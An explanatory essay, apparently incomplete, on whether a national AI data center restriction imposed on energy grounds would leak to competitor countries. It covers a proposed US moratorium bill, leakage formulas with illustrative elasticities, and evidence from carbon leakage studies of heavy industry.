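# Would a National AI Restriction on Energy Grounds Be Undercut by Competitor States?

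## What would the restriction be, and what would count as undercutting it?

A national AI restriction on energy grounds is a national law that limits artificial intelligence (AI) because of the electricity AI uses. Competitor states undercut the restriction if the restricted activity takes place on their territory instead, or if they gain a technical or economic lead from the restriction. In the United States, some members of Congress want to halt the construction of AI data centers, while others reply that a halt would give China the lead in AI.

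### Chips, data centers and electricity

An AI model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and using one takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Specialized chips do this arithmetic, and their processing capacity is usually called "AI compute." A data center is a building full of networked computers, together with its power supply and cooling. The chips turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, so cooling them takes more electricity. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a single rack of servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could have the peak power demand of 65 households by 2027.

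Developers use AI compute both to train models and to run them. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months on a huge body of data, adjusting the model's numbers until its output improves. Running the trained model, which is called inference, happens whenever a user asks it a question or a company sets it a task. A training run is a single large job with an end, while the electricity used for inference grows with the number of users and what they ask for. A simple text query now typically takes less electricity than a television does over the same time, according to the IEA. Video generation, long chains of reasoning and "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a long task by itself, can take hundreds or thousands of times more per query. Since the same data centers can be used for training and inference, limiting them restricts both.

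Data centers of all kinds used about 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025. That was about 1.7% of world consumption, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts at 28,600 TWh. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency, in its November 2026 outlook, expects data centers' use to double to 1,000 TWh by 2030, with AI sites accounting for about three quarters of the increase. Their share of world demand is still small, but the growth is very uneven. In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, developers have planned far more capacity than the grid can now support, and much of the pressure for restriction comes from places like these.

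### The forms a restriction can take

The bluntest restriction is a construction moratorium, which temporarily stops anyone from starting to build a data center or from getting a permit for one. Existing sites can keep operating.

A limit on grid connections applies at a later stage. Developers may build, but the grid operator refuses or delays the connection, or offers a "non-firm" one, under which the site must use less power when the grid is short. Developers can get around a refusal by generating their own electricity. The IEA thinks 15 to 27 gigawatts (GW) of on-site gas capacity may power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States, where slow connections are already pushing developers to generate on site. A connection limit might therefore mainly change how data centers are powered, with little effect on how many there are.

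Under an energy cap, the government limits the total electricity that data centers may use, nationally or site by site, and operators decide how to use it. AI compute can keep growing under a constant cap because newer chips do more work per unit of electricity. An efficiency standard is looser still, because it limits the electricity used per unit of computing but not the total. Recent experience gives little reason to expect such a standard to lower consumption by itself. The IEA found that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year in recent years, yet AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

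A government can also make data centers pay more for power and grid infrastructure, which has been the popular option in Congress. The House of Representatives passed the Ratepayer Protection Act by 417 votes to 3 in September 2026, before Senate Democrats blocked it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The bill would require state regulators to consider making data centers above 100 megawatts (MW) pay the full extra cost of the grid upgrades they need. Saxena (2026), in *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*, describes a stricter proposal, the No Harm Data Centers Act, which would require certain utilities to charge sites above 50 MW for the power and infrastructure that serve them, at rates approved by a federal regulator. Such rules restrict AI only to the extent that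 the extra cost deters developers, so they give developers less reason to go abroad than a freeze would.

### The American moratorium bill

The most developed proposal for a national freeze is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced in March 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York, introduced the House version in June.

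The bill covers any site where companies develop or operate AI models "at scale", a phrase it doesn't define. It sets no minimum size for these sites. It also covers any site with a capacity or peak load above 20 megawatts if it either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack or uses liquid cooling for its hardware. This second test applies whatever the computers are used for, so as worded, it could cover a scientific supercomputer that does no AI work.

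Twenty megawatts is a low threshold for this industry. A 100 MW data center can use as much power as 100,000 households (The Star, *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030*, 2025), so a 20 MW site could use as much as around 20,000. The 93 purpose-built AI data centers that the IEA tracks by satellite had a combined capacity of about 17 GW in September 2026, or about 180 MW each. Their average capacity would be around 540 MW once developers finish them, and the freeze would cover every site of that size.

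While the moratorium lasts, neither construction nor upgrading may "commence or proceed", so work on half-finished sites would also have to stop. Operators could keep running their existing data centers, but it is unclear what changes they could make to them, because the bill does not define upgrading. If replacing old chips with newer ones counts, the law would limit the country's AI compute as well as its electricity use; otherwise, compute could rise quite a lot inside the existing buildings.

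The freeze would have no end date. It would last until Congress passed one or more laws that meet a list of conditions and expressly end it. The federal government would have to review and approve AI products before their release. Workers would have to share in the economic gains from AI and robotics, with policies to prevent job losses. Any data center that a company built or upgraded afterwards could not raise consumers' electricity bills, worsen climate change, harm the environment or receive government subsidies. It would also have to create union jobs and have the consent of the communities it affects.

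Energy is only one of the bill's grounds, and arguably not the main one. Most of its findings are warnings from scientists and industry leaders about unemployment, surveillance and human extinction. The only finding about electricity is that a data center Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, is building in Louisiana will use three times as much in a year as the city of New Orleans. A country that acted on energy grounds alone could lift its freeze once new power plants and lines had caught up with demand. But the American freeze could outlast any power shortage, and companies have more reason to look abroad the longer they expect to wait. The sponsors anticipated some of this and added a ban on exporting AI hardware to countries without comparable laws.

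Neither chamber has acted on the bill since its introduction. LegiScan's *US SB4214* (2026), an entry in a legislation database, lists the Senate version as pending in the Commerce Committee, with Sanders as its only sponsor. LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026) lists the House version as also in committee, with 15 sponsors, all Democrats. Both versions will lapse when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

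Their prospects have improved. In March most lawmakers of both parties rejected the idea of a moratorium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). By June Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House committee that holds the bill, had endorsed a national moratorium, as Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reported. Democrats then won both chambers in November. Two weeks later, a group of sitting and newly elected members urged passage at a press conference, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). At least one prominent Republican, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, also wants a moratorium, as Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium* (2026) reported.

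That is still some way from a law. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majority in the Senate at 56 to 44, short of the 60 votes that most bills need there, and say it is still unclear what any AI legislation would look like. The bill would also have to get past a president whose administration has promoted data center construction.

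### Leakage and how to measure it

When a restriction in one country causes the restricted activity to rise elsewhere, economists call that rise leakage. The leakage rate is the rise elsewhere as a percentage of the fall in the restricting country.

Suppose that over the next few years, with no restriction anywhere, country A would add 10 GW of AI data centers and country B would add 6 GW. Country A now freezes construction and adds nothing. Some of the projects go to B, which ends up adding 9 GW. The fall in A is 10 GW. The rise in B that the freeze caused is 3 GW, because B would have built the other 6 GW anyway. So:

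leakage rate = (9 − 6) ÷ (10 − 0) = 30%

The two countries together add 9 GW instead of 16 GW, so 7 GW of the 10 GW that A gave up is not built in either country.

Only the part of B's 9 GW that would not have been built without the restriction is leakage, so the total doesn't show that almost everything moved. The data center industry is growing nearly everywhere. World capacity is about 120 GW, and the IEA expects roughly another 120 GW by 2030, according to TechRadar's *Power demands at AI data centers set to double by 2030*. Other countries will therefore be able to report a boom after almost any national restriction. Since nobody can observe how much they would have built without it, every leakage rate is an estimate.

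The leakage rate for the same relocation also depends on whether leakage is measured in gigawatts, AI compute, tonnes of carbon dioxide or dollars of investment. If B's chips are less efficient than A's, for instance, a given amount of compute takes more electricity in B, so the rate is higher in gigawatts than in compute.

### Four aims that relocation affects differently

Governments can want different things from the restriction, so a leakage rate alone does not show whether it has failed. In the extreme case, all 10 GW move from A to B and the leakage rate is 100%.

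If A wanted lower electricity bills and less strain on its own grid, the move doesn't undercut that goal. A's households benefit equally whether the 10 GW were built in B or not built at all, because either way they are off A's grid. The exception is a move to somewhere close by. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers*, a brief in favor of a freeze, points out that a new data center can raise bills across a utility's whole service region. It also describes a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved just over the state line, where it affected the same people's air and water. This problem hardly arises between countries with separate grids.

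The gain to A's households is less certain. TechRadar reports that the IEA has found no consistent connection between data center growth and higher electricity prices. Bills tend to rise where a utility has to build new lines and power plants and spreads the cost over all its customers. Where there is spare capacity and the data center covers the cost of serving it, other customers can even benefit. A freeze may therefore do little to hold down bills in some regions, but not because competitors undercut it.

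World emissions are another matter, since carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. If A and B produce electricity with the same carbon intensity (the carbon dioxide per unit of electricity), full relocation wipes out the whole saving. If they differ, the point at which the saving disappears is a simple ratio:

break-even leakage rate = carbon intensity in A ÷ carbon intensity in B

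If B's electricity is twice as carbon-intensive as A's, a leakage rate of 50% cancels the benefit, and a higher rate raises world emissions. If B's is cleaner, emissions fall even if everything moves. The IEA expects that by 2030 data centers will get about 60% of their electricity from natural gas in the United States, about half from coal in China, and about 70% from renewables in the European Union, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*. Coal emits roughly twice as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as gas. A move from the United States to China would therefore probably raise emissions, and a move to Europe would probably lower them.

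The third possible aim is to slow the development of AI itself. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) gives this as a central purpose of the American bill, so that "democracy [has] a chance to catch up". Success depends on the world's total AI compute and who has the use of it. Full relocation defeats the aim, apart from whatever time companies lose in moving. At 30% leakage, 7 GW go unbuilt and AI development does slow, but by less than the total suggests if the developers of the most advanced models are the ones who secure the capacity abroad.

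Finally, A may want to avoid losing ground to a rival. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum expressed this concern when he said that a moratorium would amount to waving a "surrender flag" to China, as the Los Angeles Times reports. If B is the rival, full relocation is the worst outcome for A, with 16 GW of new capacity in B and none at home. But A loses ground even if nothing moves. Without the freeze, A would have added 4 GW more than B. With the freeze and no leakage, B adds 6 GW more than A, a swing of 10 GW. Leakage of 30% increases the swing to 13 GW, but more than three quarters of that still comes from A's own decision to stop building. If the 3 GW that moved had gone to an ally of A instead, leakage would still be 30%, but the rival would have gained nothing from the move.

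## Why would other countries gain when one restricts a profitable technology?

In the example above, 3 of the 10 GW that country A gave up reappeared in country B. That number was arbitrary, but three decades of research on environmental rules show fairly clearly what a realistic one would depend on. After a restriction, customers still want the product, and the companies, money and equipment that would have supplied them still exist. Much of the leakage rate depends on where these go next.

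### Four routes abroad

Other countries gain most quickly when existing activity moves to them. Görlach and Zelljadt (2018), in *Forms and Channels of Carbon Leakage*, a report for the German Environment Agency, call this production leakage, in which output shifts from plants in one country to existing plants in another. AI work can move more easily than most production because only data has to travel. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on using cloud companies to enforce AI rules, notes that the large providers already run data centers in many countries and that customers use them remotely. The number of idle machines abroad limits how much work can move. A construction freeze gives operators little reason to move work abroad, since their existing sites keep running, but an energy cap that forced them to switch machines off would give them a strong reason to do so.

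Over several years, a restriction affects where an industry operates more through new investment than through existing facilities. In older industries, investment moves slowly. *Subglobal Climate Agreements and Energy-intensive Activities* (Lanz, Rutherford and Tilton, 2013) simulated a tax of $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide on copper producers in the highly industrialized countries and found that the location of production hardly changed. Mines and smelters are expensive and last for decades, so a tax seldom closes them early. Data centers are also expensive and can't be moved once built. But the industry is growing so fast that, on the IEA's forecast, about half of the world's 2030 capacity does not exist yet, and developers can still choose where to put much of it.

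Whether developers move depends on what they expect the host country to do. Görlach and Zelljadt ask whether places without climate rules will stay that way for the life of the investment. A developer who thinks the host will pass its own moratorium in three years has much less to gain from moving there.

Investment can also leave when a government only makes an activity more expensive. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) proposes requiring AI companies to hold permits for the arithmetic operations their models carry out, and coins the term "AI leakage" for companies relocating to avoid paying for them. To counter this, it proposes giving companies free permits in proportion to how much computing they do, with a benchmark for the electricity used per operation. The European Union protects its heavy industry in a similar way. A construction freeze has no equivalent, because a free permit to build would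 be an exemption from the freeze.

The third route is through higher prices, and it doesn't require any company to move. If one country supplies less computing, customers compete for what is left and the price rises. Sites abroad that were not worth building at the old price then become profitable, perhaps for companies that never did business in the restricting country. The Ivey Energy Centre, a Canadian research center, describes the same mechanism in oil and gas, where the price rises when someone pays to leave a deposit in the ground for good, and producers elsewhere open deposits that are profitable only at the higher price.

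Finally, a manufacturer that can't deliver chips to a frozen project will offer them to other customers, so foreign buyers who were waiting in line get them sooner or more cheaply. This reinforces the third route, since higher computing prices make expansion abroad more profitable and the extra chips reduce its cost.

Other countries can gain even if very little production moves to them. In the copper simulation, foreign mine owners sold roughly the same amount of metal at a higher price. Owners of foreign data centers would profit from a freeze in the same way, and they would profit most where new data centers are hard to build, because the price would have to rise further.

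### The leakage rate for a small cut

Three quantities determine how much activity the price mechanism moves:

- s, the share of world output that comes from outside the restricting country
- ε (epsilon), the percentage by which foreign suppliers raise their output when the price rises by 1%
- η (eta), the percentage by which customers reduce their purchases when the price rises by 1%

Economists call ε and η elasticities. Let Q be world output before the restriction and suppose the price rises by p percent. Foreign suppliers start from an output of sQ, so they add εp percent of sQ. Customers give up ηp percent of Q. The price stops rising when these two adjustments together fill the gap that the restriction left:

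cut = (εs + η) × pQ ÷ 100

The part that foreign suppliers fill is εs × pQ ÷ 100. Dividing it by the cut, p and Q drop out:

L = εs ÷ (εs + η)

Lanz and colleagues derive the same expression for a carbon tax, with an extra factor for emissions. In their version too, the rate does not depend on how strongly the restricting country's own producers react to the tax. Their reaction determines how much activity the country loses, and the formula gives the fraction of that activity that reappears abroad. L should therefore be the same whether a government makes the cut with a tax or a freeze.

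In this example, the world has 100 GW of AI capacity, ε = 2 and η = 1. One country has 75 GW and cancels 1 GW. For each 1% rise in price, foreign suppliers add 2% to their 25 GW, or 0.5 GW, and customers use 1 GW less. A price rise of about 0.67% therefore offsets the cancelled 1 GW. Foreign suppliers add 0.33 GW and customers use 0.67 GW less, so leakage is 33%.

Now suppose a country with only 2 GW of the total cancels 1 GW. The other countries have 98 GW between them, and 2% of that is 1.96 GW. The price needs to rise by only 0.34%, foreign suppliers add 0.66 GW, and leakage is 66%. The rate is twice as high because the foreign industry is so large that a slight expansion replaces most of what the small country gave up. When the large country cuts back, its competitors have to grow a lot relative to their size, which takes a bigger price rise and puts off more customers.

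However, little capacity may move abroad even when the leakage rate is high. If the large country cancels 10 GW at 33% leakage, its competitors gain 3.3 GW. If the small country closed all its capacity, its competitors would gain 1.3 GW. The large country's rivals therefore have more reason to hope for a freeze, even though the leakage rate there is lower.

Any restricted AI use that does not leak to other countries is use that customers somewhere have given up. If customers would pay any price for AI, the price elasticity of demand (η) would be zero and leakage would be 100%, whatever the restricting country's size.

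The elasticities in these examples are illustrative, and the result is sensitive to them:

| ε (foreign supply) | η (demand) | Leakage, country with 75% of capacity | Leakage, country with 2% of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 2 | 20% | 49% |
| 2 | 1 | 33% | 66% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 1 | 56% | 83% |

The right values for AI compute are not well known. In 2024, *Governing Through the Cloud* called for research on the elasticity of the compute market, which is needed to predict how far businesses would go to escape a rule. *State of AI* (2026) offers some evidence on demand, from an analysis of 100 trillion tokens (fragments of text) that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models. It found that demand is inelastic overall, which means η is below 1. Companies with critical tasks pay high prices, while hobbyists look for the cheapest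 model that will do. That would put leakage above 33% and 66% if ε is 2. But the study also found some evidence that people used very cheap models for so many more tasks that their total consumption rose, which suggests that demand responds quite strongly to price. How users choose between models at different prices is also not the same as how they would react if all AI became more expensive.

The supply elasticity depends mostly on time. In the first months of a freeze, foreign developers can't build much faster than they already are, so ε is close to zero. Over several years, they can find land, power and permits. Lanz and colleagues expect leakage to grow over time for this reason, but they also note that customers have longer to find substitutes, so the leakage rate can fall if demand adjusts faster than supply. I suspect supply adjusts faster in this industry, so a short moratorium should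 leak less than a long one.

Estimates of how trade responds to domestic energy costs vary widely, even for industries with decades of trade records. *Challenges in the Measurement of Leakage Risk* (Fowlie and Reguant, 2018) reports almost 200 plausible ways of estimating this response for American imports and exports. All of them gave the same direction of effect, but its size varied. For synthetic rubber, the middle range of export estimates ran from about 8 to 17.

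The formula is an approximation for small cuts. If a country with most of the world's capacity stopped building, the price could rise a great deal and foreign suppliers might run into shortages that a constant ε does not capture. The formula also treats computing as a single product with a single world price, but foreign capacity is a poor replacement for customers who need a data center nearby for fast responses or who must by law keep their data in the country.

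### From computing to carbon

Leakage in emissions equals leakage in computing, L, multiplied by the ratio of the carbon intensity of foreign electricity to that of domestic electricity. If the small country's L is 66% and foreign electricity is 1.5 times as carbon-intensive as its own, leakage in emissions is 0.66 × 1.5, or about 99%, and almost the whole emissions saving disappears. If foreign electricity is twice as carbon-intensive, as when coal replaces gas, leakage in emissions would be 132%, and the restriction would raise world emissions. The large country would keep half of its saving in the first case and a third in the second.

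The relevant emissions intensity is that of the power plants that produce more because of the move. Fowlie and Reguant note that regulators usually look at their own industry's emissions instead, because those are easier to measure, and that even a foreign average can mislead. For AI, a new data center that runs on its own gas turbines may be no cleaner than the one it replaces, even if the country's average is low because it has plenty of hydropower.

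Data centers that relocate can end up on cleaner or dirtier grids. *Moving bits instead of watts* (2026) models where data centers would go if companies could serve customers from other regions. In the model, moving capacity from the United States to Canada lowers emissions by 54.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and moving it from Central and Western Europe to the Nordic countries lowers them by 20.9 million. Moving it from Europe to North Africa raises them by 16.8 million, and from Europe to the Middle East by 1.4 million. Emissions rise when land, water or network connections attract data centers to a region with dirtier electricity. The paper models a choice of location driven by cost, not a ban, but developers forced to leave a country would presumably weigh the same costs.

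Emissions can also leak even when no data center moves. A country that builds fewer data centers burns less gas and coal, which slightly lowers the world price of these fuels, so other countries burn more. Böhringer and Rosendahl (2026), in *Understanding Carbon Leakage*, simulated climate policy in the European Union and found that this price effect causes more leakage than the loss of business to foreign competitors, unless fuel supply responds strongly to price and fuel demand only weakly. The two effects also reinforce each other. One country's data centers would save only a small part of the world's fuel and change its price only slightly, but the percentage of the savings that leaks need not be small.

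### When chips are the scarce input

In the formula, foreign suppliers expand because the price of computing has risen. But they may already want to expand and just be unable to get enough chips. When chip factories are running at full capacity, their output limits how much AI compute the world can add in a year. Every chip that a country bars can then go to a buyer abroad who would otherwise have had to wait. The world has as much compute as before, its price does not rise, and no customer has to use less, so leakage is 100%, even for a large country.

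That lasts until the foreign buyers run out of places to put the chips. Suppose a country cancels 10 GW of data centers, and other countries have buildings and power for 4 GW more than they were going to fill anyway. Then:

maximum leakage rate = 4 ÷ 10 = 40%

The chips for the other 6 GW have no new data centers to go into. The manufacturer might store them or cut production. Companies in the restricting country might also use some of them to replace older chips in their existing data centers, if the law allows it. The country's own AI compute then falls by less than 10 GW's worth.

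If a small country had cancelled 0.5 GW, all of it could have moved to the same 4 GW of sites abroad. The restricting country's size therefore matters here too, though for a different reason than in the formula. The ceiling on leakage also rises with time. If foreign developers get another 4 GW of sites ready the next year and the chips are still in storage, leakage from the original 10 GW climbs to 80%.

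A restriction on energy grounds moves the most AI computing abroad when chips are scarce and other countries have plenty of electricity. If the rest of the world is as short of power as the restricting country, most of the chips that country gives up will go unused. Even Denmark and Finland, which seem like natural destinations for the chips, already have oversubscribed grids.

### How other governments respond

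So far we have assumed that the other countries keep their rules unchanged. Economists and political scientists disagree about whether they would, and there are four well-known ideas about this.

Under the pollution haven hypothesis, other countries can gain from a restriction without responding to it. When trade is open, polluting industries settle where the rules are weakest, because complying with strict rules costs money. Those rules may be weak for reasons unrelated to attracting business. Early studies found no sign of such moves, but later ones did, as Lanz and colleagues note in their survey of the research. The effect is often hard to see, partly because the dirtiest industries tend to have the most expensive plants, which makes them slow to leave.

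Research on governing AI through its hardware uses the term "regulatory flight" for this. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) defines it as activities moving to less heavily regulated jurisdictions, and gives two examples: American export controls on chips encourage others to build a supply chain without American parts, and customers may prefer the cloud providers least able to monitor them. The paper lists which rules are most vulnerable as an open question. The rules it discusses are mostly about safety, such as requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers. That requirement burdens a developer far less than a ban on building, so the pressure to leave should be much stronger under an energy freeze.

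In a race to the bottom, governments weaken their rules in turn to attract or keep business. The classic case is American company law, where New Jersey introduced cheap and permissive terms for corporations in 1890 and Delaware copied them to attract companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* predicts that some states, especially those that doubt the risks of AI, may court the industry with light regulation, much as Ireland attracted multinationals with low taxes. A freeze could then have a larger effect than the formula suggests, because it would give other governments a reason to offer faster permits or cheaper power, which would raise ε.

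The political scientist Daniel Drezner calls the race to the bottom a myth. He argues that it wrongly assumes that governments listen only to investors, that rules cost enough to make companies leave, and that no country's market is large enough to give it bargaining power. His first objection is fairly strong for data centers. If voters in one country are angry about electricity bills and crowded grids, voters in the next may well become angry too once the data centers arrive. His second objection is weaker than it would be for an ordinary environmental rule, because a freeze does cost enough to make companies leave.

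The California effect is the spread of strict rules from a large market to other places, the reverse of a race to the bottom. David Vogel, another political scientist, named it after California's environmental standards, which other American states later adopted. A carmaker that wants to sell in California has to meet the state's exhaust limits wherever its factory is, and may find it easier to build all its cars that way. How often this happens is disputed. An energy restriction on AI is unlikely to spread this way because it regulates how AI services are produced, not which ones can be sold. A chatbot's answer is the same whether it comes from a data center in Virginia or Malaysia, and a user in the restricting country can buy either. The effect could arise only if the country also limited the sale of AI services from data centers that break its rules.

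The Porter hypothesis, from the economist Michael Porter, holds that strict environmental rules can make a country's companies more competitive by pushing them to find better methods they would otherwise have missed. Various studies support the modest version, that such rules lead to more innovation, but the evidence is mixed for the stronger version, that the companies end up better off. Under an energy cap, an operator who gets more computing out of each unit of electricity can grow, so some gain is possible. A freeze on construction rewards efficiency mainly inside existing buildings. Either policy may add little to the incentives that already exist. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* considers whether scrutiny of large training runs would lead developers to seek more efficient algorithms, and observes that they already have very strong reasons to do so.

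### When leakage is large

Leakage is largest when the restricted activity can easily move abroad. Answering queries with an existing model can, except for customers who need fast responses or must keep their data in the country. A half-finished data center can't be moved, and a law that stops its construction wastes most of the money already spent on it. New projects can go anywhere until the developer commits to a site.

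Foreign supply also has to respond, which takes both a high ε and spare inputs. Quick approval of data centers doesn't help a developer much if the wait for a grid connection is several years, and neither does plentiful power if the country can't buy advanced chips.

A small country that restricts AI should expect a large share of the work to move abroad, and it has few ways to prevent this. A large country should expect a smaller share to move, and it may control something the industry needs abroad, such as chips, customers or the companies that run data centers. Yi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States to see which ones foreign governments might be able to regulate through the operator's nationality. They conclude that the United States could use American operators to regulate computing resources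 that are already abroad, while other countries may find that data centers on their own soil are subject to another country's law. If the United States restricted AI at home and its companies moved the work to their overseas sites, Congress could in principle extend the restriction to those sites. A country with 2% of the world's capacity and no large cloud company of its own would not have that option.

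## How much heavy industry moved when countries regulated its pollution?

The leakage rates in the table above range from 11% to 83%, largely because nobody has good elasticities for AI compute. Heavy industry has been studied for much longer. Since the early 1990s, economists have forecast how much production and carbon dioxide would leave countries that limit their emissions. Some of these limits are now old enough for researchers to check what happened, and they have mostly found less movement than the models predicted. However, AI data centers resemble the exceptions more than the typical case.

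### What the models predict

Most forecasts come from general equilibrium models, which simulate all the industries and regions of the world economy together. The modeler runs the simulation once without a climate policy and once with a carbon price in some countries, then compares emissions in the others. Branger and Quirion (2013), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, collected 310 estimates from 25 studies, most of which used models of this kind. Without border measures to prevent leakage, the leakage estimates typically ranged from 5% to 25% and averaged 14%.

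Some of the spread comes from how many countries take part. Expanding the group from Europe (15% of world emissions) to China and all the industrialized countries except Russia (71%) lowers the predicted rate by about 7 percentage points. Group size has the same effect in the leakage formula. The models also assume different values for how readily buyers replace a domestic product with its foreign equivalent, and choosing a high value instead of a low one adds about 3.4 points. General equilibrium models gave rates about 6 points higher than models of single industries, probably because most single-industry models leave out the effect on world fuel prices.

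It is less clear whether deeper emissions cuts cause more leakage. In one model of Europe, leakage rose from 15% to 21% when the target went from a 10% cut to a 30% cut, while in another it fell from 32% to 27%. The factors that Branger and Quirion could compare together explain only about half of the variation between estimates.

A newer review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), found an even wider spread for systems in which a government caps total emissions and companies trade permits to emit. Across 25 modeling studies, leakage ranged from −8% to 90% and averaged 27%. (A negative rate means that emissions elsewhere fall, for example because cleaner technology spreads.) Leakage was again lower when the system covered more of the world's emissions. But general equilibrium models gave rates about 17 points lower than other models, whereas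 the older review found that they gave higher rates. This may be because many of the other models in the newer sample cover only the energy sector or a few carbon-intensive industries. A forecast for AI would therefore depend as much on the choice of model as on the industry.

### Factories under the European carbon market

The European Union's Emissions Trading System, launched in 2005, covers more than 12,000 power stations and factories in 31 countries. Each must hand in one permit for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits.

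*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) used official records to compare French manufacturers inside and outside the EU Emissions Trading System from 1996 to 2012. Some regulated firms closely resemble unregulated ones because the rules apply to individual sites. A site that burns fuel is covered if its capacity is at least 20 megawatts (MW) of heat, so a firm with a 25 MW site and a 5 MW site is regulated, while a firm with two 15 MW sites is not, although both have 30 MW in total. The study matched 149 regulated firms with unregulated ones in the same industry and tracked how the gap in their emissions changed. By this measure, the system cut the regulated firms' emissions by 14% in 2005–2007 and by 16% in 2008–2012.

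If these firms had moved their dirtiest work abroad, their output or employment should have fallen, or their imports of materials and parts should have risen. The study detected none of these changes. Imports were 4.5% higher in the second period, but that is well within the margin of error. Even an increase at the top of that margin would explain at most a tenth of the fall in emissions per euro of value added. The firms had instead invested in cleaner production equipment, such as more efficient boilers.

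The margins of error are wide, though. Value added in the first period fell by an estimated 5%, with a standard error of 8.5 percentage points, so the data fit anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a tenth. The study is good evidence against a mass departure of French industry, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

Trade records for Europe as a whole also show no sign that production left. *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?* (Naegele and Zaklan, 2019) calculated the carbon embodied in traded goods, meaning the emissions from making them. If production had left, Europe should have imported more embodied carbon in the industries where permits cost the most. The paper tried four measures of how strict the system was for each industry, and looked at both net trade and trade between pairs of countries, but found no evidence of leakage. Naegele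 and Zaklan's preliminary work, *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, put the carbon cost at between 0.1% and 50% of the product's price, and still found no link to imports.

Multinational companies should find it easiest to move, since they already have sites in other countries. According to Chen and colleagues, *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) found no significant evidence that such companies shifted their emissions out of the EU.

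### New investment moved more than existing production

Chen and colleagues pooled measurements from several emissions trading systems and found that the effects on international trade and on transfers within companies were too small to distinguish from zero. But companies under a trading system clearly put more of their new investment into places without one.

China tried out emissions trading in some regions before it had a national system. Permits in these pilots cost only about $5 per tonne on average, yet within about three years the regulated companies were setting up more subsidiaries in other Chinese regions and abroad. Studies of European companies also found that investment shifted, especially in industries that trade a lot or need relatively little capital.

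These findings can't be converted into a leakage rate. Some of the studies count subsidiaries, and a new subsidiary could be a steelworks or a sales office. One study of the European system found a small amount of investment leakage overall. The contrast with the trade results still matters for AI, because a construction freeze affects only new data centers.

### Imports under the Kyoto Protocol

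The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emission targets for the EU and 37 industrialized countries. China and India had no targets, and the United States never ratified the treaty. Before it took effect, models predicted leakage of 5% to 130%, where leakage is the share of emission cuts offset by increases in countries without targets. At the top of that range, the treaty would have raised world emissions.

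Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage*, used data on trade between 40 countries in 12 industries from 1995 to 2007. They estimated the carbon embodied in each trade flow, including emissions from the exporter's own suppliers, such as power plants. They tested whether these flows changed once one of the trading partners had a binding Kyoto emissions target, controlling for other changes in each country that might have led it to accept one. A target raised a country's imports of embodied carbon from countries without targets by about 8%, and the imports became about 3% more carbon-intensive. At least five of the 12 industries showed robust signs of leakage, including basic metals, paper, and mineral products such as cement and glass, but textiles and wood products did not.

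The 8% is a rise in the carbon dioxide embodied in imports, whereas a leakage rate divides that rise by the country's own emissions cut. Suppose a country's imports from countries without targets embody 50 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, so an 8% rise adds 4 million tonnes. Leakage through this trade is 10% if the country cut its own emissions by 40 million tonnes, but 50% if it cut them by only 8 million.

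Later work suggests the rate may have been high. Felbermayr (2018) reported that Kyoto reduced emissions inside the committed countries but had no effect on their carbon footprints, which count emissions from everything a country consumes, wherever it was made. If the footprint stays the same while domestic emissions fall, imports have made up the difference. But failing to detect a change in footprints doesn't prove that imports cancelled the whole cut.

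This is hard to reconcile with the European results, but both could be right. The Kyoto study covers every policy that committed countries adopted to meet their targets, and its data end in 2007, when the European carbon market was only three years old. The European studies isolate the effect of that one market.

### Lead batteries: a clear case of displacement

In January 2009 the United States lowered its limit on lead in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter, while Mexico kept its limit at 1.5. Most of the American plants that exceeded the new limit recycled lead-acid batteries, such as car batteries. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) tracks the battery-recycling industry in both countries.

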